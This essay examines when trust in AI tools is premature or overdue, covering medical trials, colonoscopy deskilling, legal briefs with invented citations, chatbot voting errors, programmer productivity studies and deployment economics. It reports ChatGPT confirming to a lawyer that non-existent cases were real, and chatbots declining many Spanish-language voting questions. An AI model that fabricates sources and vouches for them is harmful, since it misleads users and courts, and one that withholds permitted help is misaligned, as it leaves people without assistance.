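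Doctors can also accept too much of an AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

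The trial shows that trained doctors can follow bad advice even when they are free to ignore it. It doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because both groups had it. An AI system that was wrong in half of all cases would also be far less accurate than it needs to be to help most doctors, so the 14-point difference is weak evidence of how much harm a system that rarely errs would do.

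The results of the two experiments may differ because the doctors received different kinds of advice. The radiologists saw a probability next to the kind of image they had spent years learning to read. The doctors in Pakistan saw a written argument for a diagnosis, and Jones and colleagues found with students that a conversation with a language model can lead people to abandon a correct answer. The same specialist may therefore need both encouragement to use a good image-reading tool and a warning about a chatbot.

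### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. The tool would then look better compared with unaided doctors, even if it hadn't improved.

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this effect because AI helps there. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI is beneficial in medicine is strongest for colonoscopy and breast screening. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI highlights possible growths on the screen.

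Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they used AI for some patients, and found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 they examined without it. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

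If the cause was loss of skill, it happened quickly, and to doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. The centres also became much busier, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before the AI was introduced. Since randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, something else had probably reduced it for everyone, such as a heavier workload or healthier patients. Alternatively, the doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for. A fairer test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well both groups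 do without it.

Even a real loss of skill wouldn't necessarily make AI a bad choice. Suppose AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, but detection falls six points below its original level when doctors who have grown used to AI work without it. A clinic would then have a higher overall detection rate if it used AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies, because 6 / (6 + 8) is 0.43. A clinic that used AI in every room would gain the full eight points, but would fall six points below its original rate if the system failed. A clinic that bought a single machine and rotated its doctors through that room could detect less overall than it did before.

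### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Most tests of language models in medicine use written cases, but Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried one with real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. A green light means the model found no problem, yellow means the clinician may want to look at its comments, and red means she has to read them before going on, though she still makes every decision.

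*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

At first, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left problems uncorrected in roughly 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, tracked who was using it and coached those who weren't. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool. The tool went from almost useless to useful although the model's accuracy stayed the same, and a manager who had judged it by the first few weeks would have dropped it.

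Over time, these clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from the tool. The Polish study seemed to find the opposite. The tools' designs could explain the difference. AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already made, so she has to think before she gets help, whereas the colonoscopy system highlights growths while the doctor is still looking.

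The benefit to patients is less certain. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a valuable tool's effect would be hard to detect with this measure. The reviewers also judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and both organizations had an interest in a good result.

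The clinics' circumstances probably helped too. Many of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors and treat every kind of complaint, so they make more errors for a model to catch than hospital specialists would. On the other hand, GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, so its modest effect is a poor reason for a clinic to turn those models down.

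## Chatbots: unchecked answers and unused help

Penda Health knew what its clinicians used AI Consult for, and it coached the ones who ignored the alerts. Most chatbot users get no such help. They choose the task, judge the answer and decide whether to check it.

Chatbots make those decisions unusually hard. A mammography program does one job, so its record is a fair guide to how it will do next time. A chatbot does thousands of tasks, and its skill at translating a letter is weak evidence that it can work out a tax bill. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Developers also release a new version every few months, so an opinion from last winter may be about a model that the company has since replaced.

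### Invented citations in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. One of his lawyers researched the case with ChatGPT, and the firm filed a brief citing court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about such filings. It had about 712 entries in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them decisions from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. Between those dates, the list grew by an average of about five entries a day. Some of the growth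 may come from judges looking harder or from volunteers sending in older cases.

The penalties vary widely. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Another court referred a lawyer for possible discipline (Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026)). Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned that false citations also waste the opposing side's money and the court's time (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

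These cases are strong evidence that people trusted AI too early, because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a decision exists. But they don't reliably show how often this happens, since nobody counts the filings that people prepare with AI, and Charlotin's list doesn't include lawyers who misread real cases without a chatbot.

Many people on the list had no lawyer. Without a chatbot, they might have had no legal help, and a filing with one false citation could still be better than what they would have written alone. Lawyers have less excuse, and Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that they keep making the mistake despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

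### Whether AI legal research is worth the checking

Some lawyers avoid AI. One of them, Bloch, told Fortune (2026) that she had tried it for legal research and found it prone to making things up, even when the tool was built for legal work. Whether she is right to avoid it depends on how much time the tools save, how long their answers take to check, and what happens when an error is missed.

The best-known error rates come from Magesh and colleagues (2025), who tested research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026), including some that misdescribed a real case, which is harder to spot than an invented case. The researchers ran the tests in 2024 and deliberately made many of the questions difficult.

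Suppose that a lawyer needs 20 citations for a brief, and can either do the research by hand or put five questions to an AI tool:

| Input | Value | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Research by hand | 5 hours | Assumed |
| Research with AI | 1 hour | Assumed |
| Checking 20 citations | 2 hours | Assumed, at six minutes each |
| Replacing a wrong answer | 1 hour | Assumed |
| Lawyer's time | $300 an hour | Assumed |
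| Wrong answers | 17% to 33% | Measured, on 2024 tools |
| Sanction | $3,000 to $39,000 | Known from single cases, not an average |
| Chance of a sanction for an unchecked brief | About 1% | A guess |

Researching a brief by hand costs $1,500. With AI, the lawyer spends one hour on research, two on checking, and between 0.85 and 1.65 hours replacing wrong answers. That comes to roughly $1,155 to $1,395, so she saves $105 to $345. The saving disappears if each citation takes seven to nine minutes to check instead of six.

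On these figures, Bloch loses little by refusing. If newer tools are wrong only 5% of the time, the saving rises to $525 per brief, or about $26,000 a year for someone who writes 50. The measured error rates are two years old, so a lawyer who still relies on them could be making an expensive mistake.

A lawyer who skips the checks spends $300, which saves her another $855 to $1,095. The chance of a sanction is the least reliable number in the table. If Americans had filed 150,000 documents with AI-researched citations since 2023, the 1,492 listed cases would be about 1% of them. At that rate, even a $39,000 sanction adds an expected cost of $390, less than half the cost of checking.

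Fines alone may therefore give lawyers too little reason to check, which could help explain why the problem persists. If a false citation also lost the client a $200,000 claim, a 1% chance of that would mean an expected loss of $2,000, and checking would be well worth it. But the client bears that loss, not the lawyer who decides whether to check.

### Wrong answers about voting

Voters also tend to have a good alternative to chatbots, since election offices publish deadlines and polling places online. In November 2026, the US broadcaster NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what people really ask.

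In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, whereas deadlines that were too early would only have hurried people.

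Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated a third of the time, compared with a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Someone who had learned to trust Claude with spreadsheets would have had no way of guessing its error rate on voting questions.

Anthropic disputes how well the test represents what users see. A spokesman said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through the interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found the developer and web versions similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since Proof News had earlier found that the same Claude model gave different answers in the two versions. A published side-by-side test would be needed to settle the dispute.

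Even ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten is too high for this task. Asking a chatbot instead of opening the official page might save a voter two minutes, which by the break-even formula justifies almost no loss of accuracy. Asking is still sensible if she then follows the link to the election office. Nobody has measured how many people follow the link, or how many missed a vote because of a wrong answer.

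The chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Refusing to answer avoids misleading voters, but it doesn't help them vote. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

The case for chatbots is stronger when someone is choosing between candidates. The New Republic recounts that a man in Baltimore spent about 20 hours researching one ballot, and an hour on the next with Claude's summaries. Few voters spend 20 hours, and many would otherwise guess based on a name or a party. A summary with some mistakes might leave them better informed, depending on how bad the mistakes are. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes another test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The nonprofit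 found a clear error in only 5.1% of its answers across all questions, so the error rate seems to depend heavily on what researchers ask and how they define an error.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months, became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's answer was about food. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None made that mistake, but he found that they left out things a patient should know.

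Doctors who go looking for bad answers find plenty. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a test in which they graded 888 answers from four chatbots to questions that patients might ask. They called between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Meta's Llama) of the answers problematic, and between 5% and 13% unsafe. In a more recent test of five chatbots, a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", according to Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

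These studies grade text. They don't show what a patient would do after reading it, or what she would have done otherwise.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems, then tried to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three chatbots, while the control group used whatever they liked, usually a search engine.

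| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Much of the chatbots' knowledge never reached the users. Users often left out important symptoms, and the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. In about half of those conversations, users failed to pick out the right suggestion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study that found a similar problem. Only 31% of ChatGPT-4's 94 answers were correct when researchers gave it the kind of incomplete description a patient might type.

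So a high score on a medical exam is a bad reason for a patient to trust a chatbot. But people in the trial who searched the web made as many wrong decisions about what to do as those who used chatbots, so the trial isn't evidence that chatbots make patients worse off. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out that web searches have their own faults, such as showing people severe but unlikely diseases first.

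The chatbots were also only moderately good at judging urgency by themselves, with an accuracy of 56.3%. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* gives a range of 47% to 62% for laypeople in earlier studies. The comparison is rough because the studies used different cases, but it suggests that users would have gained little on this question even if they had followed the advice exactly. The trial used 2024 models, including GPT-4o. Its participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe her symptoms more fully or less calmly.

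A purpose-built tool may do better because it asks the questions itself. In the same triage study, a symptom checker correctly judged the urgency of 91% of real cases that health services had misjudged. The researchers worked from written case descriptions, though, so the checker wasn't tested with confused patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study that tracked patients' intentions and the care they later got, and found that an AI symptom checker reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare.

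Patients may also be more cautious than the worst cases suggest. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. But these were stated intentions, and few researchers have observed what patients actually do.

The harm to vulnerable users is the hardest to assess. Families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to the deaths of relatives in distress. A chatbot may give some people in distress support they would not have looked for elsewhere, while others may talk to it instead of to someone who could have helped them. Finding the net harm would require comparing similar people with and without access to chatbots, and lawsuits can't provide that comparison.

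### Bans in New York and Italy

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices. It cited harm to learning and doubts about whether the answers were safe and accurate. The schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy in May, writing that fear had led the city to overlook the technology's potential.

Later evidence partly supports the ban, even though it looks like a clear case of premature distrust. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version with teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by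 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam.

Schools want students to learn, and without a chatbot students do the work themselves. They could therefore have learned less with the plain chatbot of early 2023 than with none, however good its answers were. The city also changed its mind quickly, ending the ban within five months. The ban probably did the most harm to teachers who could have used ChatGPT to prepare lessons and to students with no access at home.

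At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The authority's main concerns were privacy and the lack of age checks, so the order is a poor example of distrust of ChatGPT's abilities. The block is still a useful test of what people lose when they suddenly can't use ChatGPT.

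Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while more people used tools to get round the block. If that is right, each Italian programmer lost about one day's work. But when the same two economists later studied more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

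The two results are hard to reconcile, but the later study is the better guide because it covers far more people and also measures quality. It does not establish whether ChatGPT was helping the average Italian programmer in early 2023.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

Two years later, experienced programmers could still be wrong about whether AI was helping them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

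Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. At those rates, a task that would take 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, and the developer would think that AI had saved about 30 minutes. The developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves, probably because they never saw the same task done both ways.

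METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results:

| | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

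Both of the later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation too.

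So the right level of trust probably changed within about a year. On METR's central estimates, a developer whose tasks would take 20 hours a week by hand would have spent almost four hours more on them if she used AI in early 2025. If she read about the first trial, gave up on AI and still wasn't using it in early 2026, she was losing about 3.6 hours a week, and perhaps considerably more. A colleague who insisted throughout that AI saved him time was wrong in early 2025 and probably right in early 2026, although his judgement hadn't improved.

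The benefit of AI tools is also getting harder to measure. People who depend on a tool won't work without it, even for an experiment, and their own reports of how much it helps are unreliable.

### What unused help costs

The best field evidence of what people lose by not using AI comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

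A company with 1,000 similar agents that waited a year to introduce the assistant would have lost about a year's work from 150 agents. This estimate is based on a fair comparison, because the company in the study gave agents the assistant at different times.

It is much less clear whether this finding applies in 2026. The assistant ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, and current models can handle many requests without an agent, so the gain could now be far larger. However, the company had trained the assistant on its own conversations, including those of its best agents. Much of the benefit seems to have come from passing those agents' methods on to beginners, and a company that buys access to a general chatbot might not get that benefit. When a system replies to customers directly, there is also no agent to catch its mistakes.

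The measured gains are smaller across the whole economy. A national tracker found that 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, and that it saved the equivalent of 2.2% of all working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If users and non-users work similar hours, the average user saved about 4.9% of their working time, or nearly two hours in a 40-hour week. People spent 6.3% of all working hours using AI, so each hour of use saved roughly 21 minutes.

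Most American employees still use AI at work only occasionally, if at all. In August 2026, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use reached 44% in technology companies but was between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

It would be a mistake to read the remaining 47% as people who distrust AI. A roofer has little use for a chatbot on a roof. In an earlier Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, non-users whose employers provided AI tools gave a range of reasons, and could choose more than one. The first four figures come from Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, and the last from a report by the news agency UNB:

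| Reason for not using AI | Share of non-users with access |
|---|---|
| They prefer to work the way they do now | 46% |
| Privacy, security or compliance | 43% |
| Ethical opposition | 43% |
| They don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% |
| They tried it and found it unhelpful | About 25% |

Only the last group has clearly rejected AI because of how it performed. Their distrust counts as premature if a current model would help them and they haven't tried one. The 39% may include some people with an outdated idea of what AI can do and others who are right about their jobs. Someone who objects on ethical grounds might accept that the tool works well.

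These figures allow a rough estimate of the time lost to non-use. If every non-user could save as much time as current users do, the country would be giving up about 2.7% of its working hours. If only a quarter of them could, the loss would be about 0.7%, or 16 minutes a week averaged over all workers. Each person in that quarter would still be losing nearly two hours a week.

Both numbers are probably too high for the tools that people had in May 2026. The people with the most to gain have probably started using AI already, and Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for Gallup that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs in the first place. The savings are also self-reported, and METR's developers reported saving time when they were losing it. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users in Gallup's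 November results said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. As models improve, people who refuse to use them will lose more, and that loss will be slow to appear in surveys of current users.

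## How fast to deploy a system that is still improving

A company or regulator that decides when to release an AI system makes the choice for many people at once, often for years, whereas a worker who gives up on a chatbot can try it again next week. The options are to release the system now, wait for a better version, or release it in stages, starting with a few places or tasks.

Waiting deprives people of any benefit the system would already provide, while early release exposes them to errors that a later version might not make. Some faults appear only when people use the system, so a developer that waits may learn little. A bad early failure can also cause a backlash that keeps a good system out of use for years.

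### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of a forest. A country that keeps its forest can still clear it for farming later, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it. Keeping the forest therefore has extra value, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks, but only if the country may learn more about how valuable the forest is while it waits.

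Suppose that a health service is thinking of replacing its triage nurses with an AI system for ten years. There is a 60% chance that the system would bring a net benefit of $10 million a year, and a 40% chance that it would do $10 million of net harm a year. It takes a year to find out which. In this invented example, the expected values over ten years are:

| | Replace everyone now | Wait a year | Try it on a tenth of patients for a year |
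|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, evidence arrives anyway | $20m | $54m | $54.2m |
| Reversible, evidence arrives anyway | $56m | $54m | $54.2m |
| Irreversible, evidence comes only from use | $20m | $18m | $54.2m |
| Reversible, evidence comes only from use | $56m | $50m | $54.2m |

In the top row, the health service can't rehire its nurses once they have left. Waiting gives up an expected $2 million in the first year, but it avoids a 40% chance of nine bad years, and avoiding that risk is worth $36 million. If the health service could rehire the nurses, it would do better to start at once and stop if the system turned out to be harmful. If the health service can get evidence about the system only by using it, waiting is the worst choice whether or not the nurses can return.

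The small trial is either the best option or within $2 million of it in every row. That result assumes that the health service can always end the trial and can learn as much from a tenth of its patients as from all of them, though a trial that size could easily miss a rare fault.

### A model in which adoption takes decades

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but might have disastrous uses. A disaster would damage the sectors using the new technology, and some couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first and the others should follow increasingly quickly.

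In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and one that does takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. By the paper's formula, the chance that a disaster will ever happen falls to about 13% after ten years without one and 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

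A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly only when the damage it could do is larger than its output. In that case, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay matters less because most of the benefit lies far in the future. In sectors where the potential damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The long wait also depends on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. With growth of 2.6% a year, it is only about 6% more productive after a decade, so waiting sacrifices little output. Under the formula, a sector where a disaster would cost as much as the sector produces should adopt the technology immediately if it is already 25% more productive. If a disaster would cost twice as much, the technology would have to be about 94% more productive.

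Reversibility matters even more, because if every sector could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The model is therefore a weak argument against robotaxis, which a regulator can order off the road within days. It is a better argument for caution in schools, where Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that language models may be impossible to withdraw even once they are clearly harming learning.

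Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government can improve on this by allowing the technology in the safer sectors and banning it in the most dangerous ones until a set date. It needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not exactly how much damage each would suffer.

### Delay is irreversible too

If a city waits for better robotaxis, the people human drivers kill in the meantime can't benefit from them later. The OECD discusses a similar problem with climate policy. A government that delays may avoid wasting money it can't recover, but if warming is a real danger, the damage grows while it waits. Delaying a medical tool's release by a year is worthwhile only if what people learn in that year prevents more harm than the delay causes.

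Caution can also discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the law seemed likely to extend product liability. Some patients may have missed a treatment because nobody developed it, though fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer good implants.

The other objection to waiting is that some things can be learned only by deploying the system. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, and they say that relaxing this assumption could justify early experiments. RAND assumed that driverless cars would improve faster the more they were used, but Waymo's cars improved greatly with only a small fleet in real service.

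*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can wait, run a pilot or deploy AI fully. Expecting much better AI next year can be a reason to hold off today, especially if the company can't easily swap the current system for the new one. A pilot lets staff learn skills they can use with the later system. But the company may do better to deploy now if it would learn a lot from full use, or if the current system already earns a good return.

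A regulator may also know less than developers do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxing risky AI doesn't lead to the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited test and use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

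In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) recommend that regulators cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows probably has private reasons for concern, and its caution then protects the public as well. In their model, the cap gives the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and want. But they assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, so their case for a cap is weaker for a service that a regulator can shrink overnight.

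### Where to set the approval threshold

Drug regulators have long had to decide how much evidence to demand while patients wait. They can approve a drug that doesn't work or refuse one that does. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, and an effective one has about an 80% chance. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out that trial designers took these numbers from other industries, mainly manufacturing. A factory that throws away a good part does much less harm than a regulator that refuses dying patients an effective drug.

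For a trial of fixed size, changing the threshold has these effects:

| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Effective drugs approved, out of 100 | Ineffective drugs approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 71 | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 98 | 25 |

If half of the drugs tested are effective, loosening the threshold from 2.5% to 25% approves 18 more effective drugs and 22.5 more ineffective ones per 200 tested. That is worthwhile if refusing an effective drug does at least 1.2 times as much harm as approving an ineffective one. Tightening the threshold to 1.2% keeps out about one more ineffective drug but loses nine effective ones, so it makes sense only if approving an ineffective drug does about seven times as much harm as refusing an effective one.

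Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the harm that diseases do in the United States to find the approval threshold with the lowest expected harm for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they calculated that an ineffective drug should have a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, the chance should be 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual standard. The 2015 working paper gave figures of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The method also sets the size of the trial, based on how many patients would get an ineffective treatment during it and how many will depend on its result.

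The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should demand less evidence for a diagnostic AI where existing care is poor, because refusing a good tool does more harm there.

A looser threshold could backfire if it encouraged companies to submit more drugs that don't work. If only a tenth of the drugs submitted were effective, raising the threshold from 2.5% to 25% would be worthwhile only if refusing an effective drug did at least about 11 times as much harm as approving an ineffective one. A regulator that relaxes its standard therefore needs to monitor what companies submit.

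Unlike a drug, an AI system keeps changing. If a regulator refuses a drug, patients may wait a decade for another, but a better version of an AI system may be ready within months. Refusing the current version then does less harm, as long as the regulator reviews the next one promptly. Approving a bad version may also do less harm than approving a bad drug, if somebody notices the fault and the developer can correct it quickly.

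### What happened after the Uber and Cruise crashes

A regulator that sets the right threshold can still lose public support after a crash. But the two best-known cases in the driverless car industry suggest that the damage falls mainly on the company responsible.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself while an employee supervised from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in 2019 that the employee had been looking at her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The board also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among the employees supervising its cars.

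On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor connection but hadn't told officials about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation.

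The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Its surveys provide a rough measure of public opinion before and after each crash:

| | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Official response | Arizona suspended testing after eight days | California suspended driverless permits after 22 days |
| Return to the road | Supervised testing after nine months | Supervised testing in Arizona after seven months |
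| Later history | Uber sold the business in December 2020 | General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Other companies | Toyota paused its tests, while Waymo opened a paid service in Phoenix that December | Waymo kept its permits and expanded |
| Afraid to ride, before the crash | 63% | 68% |
| Afraid to ride, in the months after | 73% | 66% |
| Afraid to ride, a year later | 71% | 61% |

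AAA later added an "unsure" option, so the two columns aren't comparable. Fear rose by ten points after Herzberg's death and had hardly fallen by January 2019. It didn't rise after the Cruise crash, but it was already high. Many other things happened between the surveys, including crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, so these changes don't measure the effect of one crash.

Waymo grew quickly despite both crashes. It gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024, ten months after California suspended Cruise. The industry-wide halt that Kalra of RAND had feared didn't happen.

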